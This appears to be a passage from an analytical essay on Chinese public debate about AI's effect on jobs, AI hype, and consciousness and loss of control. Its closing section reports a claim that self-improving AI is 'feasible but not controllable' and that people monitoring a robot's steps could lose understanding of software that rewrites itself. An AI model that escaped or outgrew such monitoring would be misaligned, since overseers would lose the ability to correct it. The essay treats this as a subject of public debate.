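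Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, gives a reason to fear the worse outcome. In Peking University's *Prof. Zhang Dandan* (2024), she argues that earlier technology usually combined with people's skills and made them more productive, whereas ChatGPT makes some simple mental labour unnecessary. This describes the danger reasonably well, but "simple" already looks out of date. At a 2023 panel in Shanghai reported by Wenhui Daily, Li Shuang, an executive at the employment-services company CIIC, suggested as a rule of thumb that AI would probably replace any job whose decisions take less than five seconds. That rule also looks out of date. Less than two years later, METR found that the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

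Zhang's forecast is plausible, but no employment data for 2026 was available to show whether employers have actually cut white-collar jobs faster than manual ones, which is the outcome his audience cares about. METR's results measure what models can do, not whom companies have dismissed. Comparing total white-collar and manual job losses would not be a fair test either, because manual jobs might shrink faster for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a property slump that put builders out of work. A better test would compare hiring in office occupations more and less exposed to AI, among people of the same age and in the same region, before and after companies adopted the tools.

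The part about manual work will also stop being true at some point if Huang is right. A parent in Yangpu who steers a ten-year-old towards a trade because robots are clumsy is betting that they will still be clumsy in 2035. Manual workers have some protection because robots have to be manufactured, shipped and repaired, while a company can copy software to a million users overnight. Even if a robot can do a cleaner's job in 2029, robots won't replace every cleaner that year.

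Zhang's advice to individuals is mostly sensible. Yicai reports that he wants people to maintain their critical thinking, imagination, and own character and viewpoint. He adds that it is safer to become a "hexagon warrior", Chinese slang for an all-rounder whose ratings reach all six corners of a chart. In Yangpu, he also told people to read widely, study across disciplines and learn to use AI, on the principle of knowing your opponent as well as yourself.

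The advice to mix skills works like spreading savings over several investments, and it protects less when the risks are linked. If AI has a 50% chance of making each of a person's three skills worthless, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if one general-purpose model learns all three at about the same time, the chance is close to 50% again. Reading widely mostly adds intellectual skills, which Zhang himself calls exposed. By his own argument, the safest mixture would include a physical skill, such as snowboarding, in which he has a certificate, though he doesn't draw that conclusion in either report.

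Learning to use AI is the easiest part to defend, since it helps under nearly any forecast. Liang Gebi of Microsoft told the 2023 panel about a product manager who couldn't write code but used ChatGPT to build a working iPhone chat app in seven days. Zhang makes the same point about 2026, when ordinary people can build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for them) by describing what they want. This helps people like the product manager, but it can hurt the engineers who would otherwise have built the app.

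### Hype

Zhang's tone is calm, and he does not attack the companies in either talk. Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, does attack them in a speech that Sina carried on 20 July 2026, *朱松纯两万字演讲*. Zhu argues that American technology companies, investors and politicians have used a story about a race to AGI to draw the world's capital into American data centres and chips. He expects the bubble to burst but the infrastructure and talent to stay in America, as the fibre-optic cables did after the dot-com crash.

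Zhu says marketing has turned three ideas into ways of attracting investment. The first is that a large language model is AGI, or will be with a few more steps. The second is the popular version of the scaling law, in which AGI will emerge if companies keep adding data, parameters and computing power. The third is the warning that AI may exterminate humanity, which he thinks start-ups use to look powerful and keep their valuations high. His example is Anthropic, which he accuses of withholding a model as too dangerous while preparing to sell shares, a practice he says has been nicknamed "Oppenheimer-style marketing".

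Zhu and Zhang therefore treat Anthropic in opposite ways. Zhang cites one of its forecasts to a hall of residents as information about their jobs, while Zhu would probably tell them to ask what the company was selling. That is a fair question to put to Zhang, because a company that sells AI to employers gains if they believe AI can replace staff, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Zhu also has something to sell, since the same speech promotes his own route to AGI and an AGI platform for government and industry.

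Parts of Zhu's case are weaker. He says that language models are statistical pattern-matchers with no real reasoning, but it is difficult to see what would count as evidence of reasoning if working out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle doesn't. Ma and colleagues offer him a better argument, since neither METR's tasks nor the ARC puzzles test whether a system sets its own tasks based on its own values. Zhu's claim that talk of danger is a sales pitch is also hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same speech, that in June 2026 the American government made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its most advanced models on national security grounds. He takes this as a move in a contest between states, but cutting off a company's foreign customers doesn't help it sell.

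The two men come closest on public anxiety. Zhu complains that Chinese social media accounts spread sensational headlines and stoke worry, and Zhang sees calming people down as part of his work. Zhu tells people that the threat is largely fictional, while Zhang tells them that AI is spreading quickly and that they can prepare. Zhang's message requires much more trust in the technology's progress than Zhu's does.

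### Consciousness and loss of control

Zhang doesn't discuss machine consciousness in either report of his September talks. He says the human mind is extremely complex, but he is talking about whether AI can learn the mind's regularities, which a model could do without feeling anything. Huang told Zhidongxi that consciousness in the narrow human sense hasn't appeared in AI, but that AI already responds in ways that resemble conscious behaviour.

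The two reports also contain nothing from Zhang on regulation or on people losing control of AI. He may cover both in his books, but the omission is noticeable in talks that encourage ordinary people to build agents, because an agent acts on its user's behalf and can do damage that a chatbot's wrong answer can't do by itself. In Shanghai three years earlier, Musk had called for regulation of systems more capable than people, and Zhang Bo had called for AI that was safe, trustworthy and controllable.

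Huang's answer shows why the subject is hard to leave out. He says that engineers will never let robots act outside set rules, and that they can monitor every step from perception to action and intervene before a robot moves. But he also calls self-evolution, in which AI improves itself, "feasible but not controllable". His assurance depends on people understanding the software they monitor, and they could lose that understanding if a system keeps rewriting itself. Huang doesn't want to exaggerate the danger. He suggests that people and AI may coexist rationally because people need food and AI needs electricity, although both need land, and crops and data centres can't easily share it. Zhang called his own September talk "How Can Humans Coexist?", but the reports of it describe coexistence between workers and their tools.
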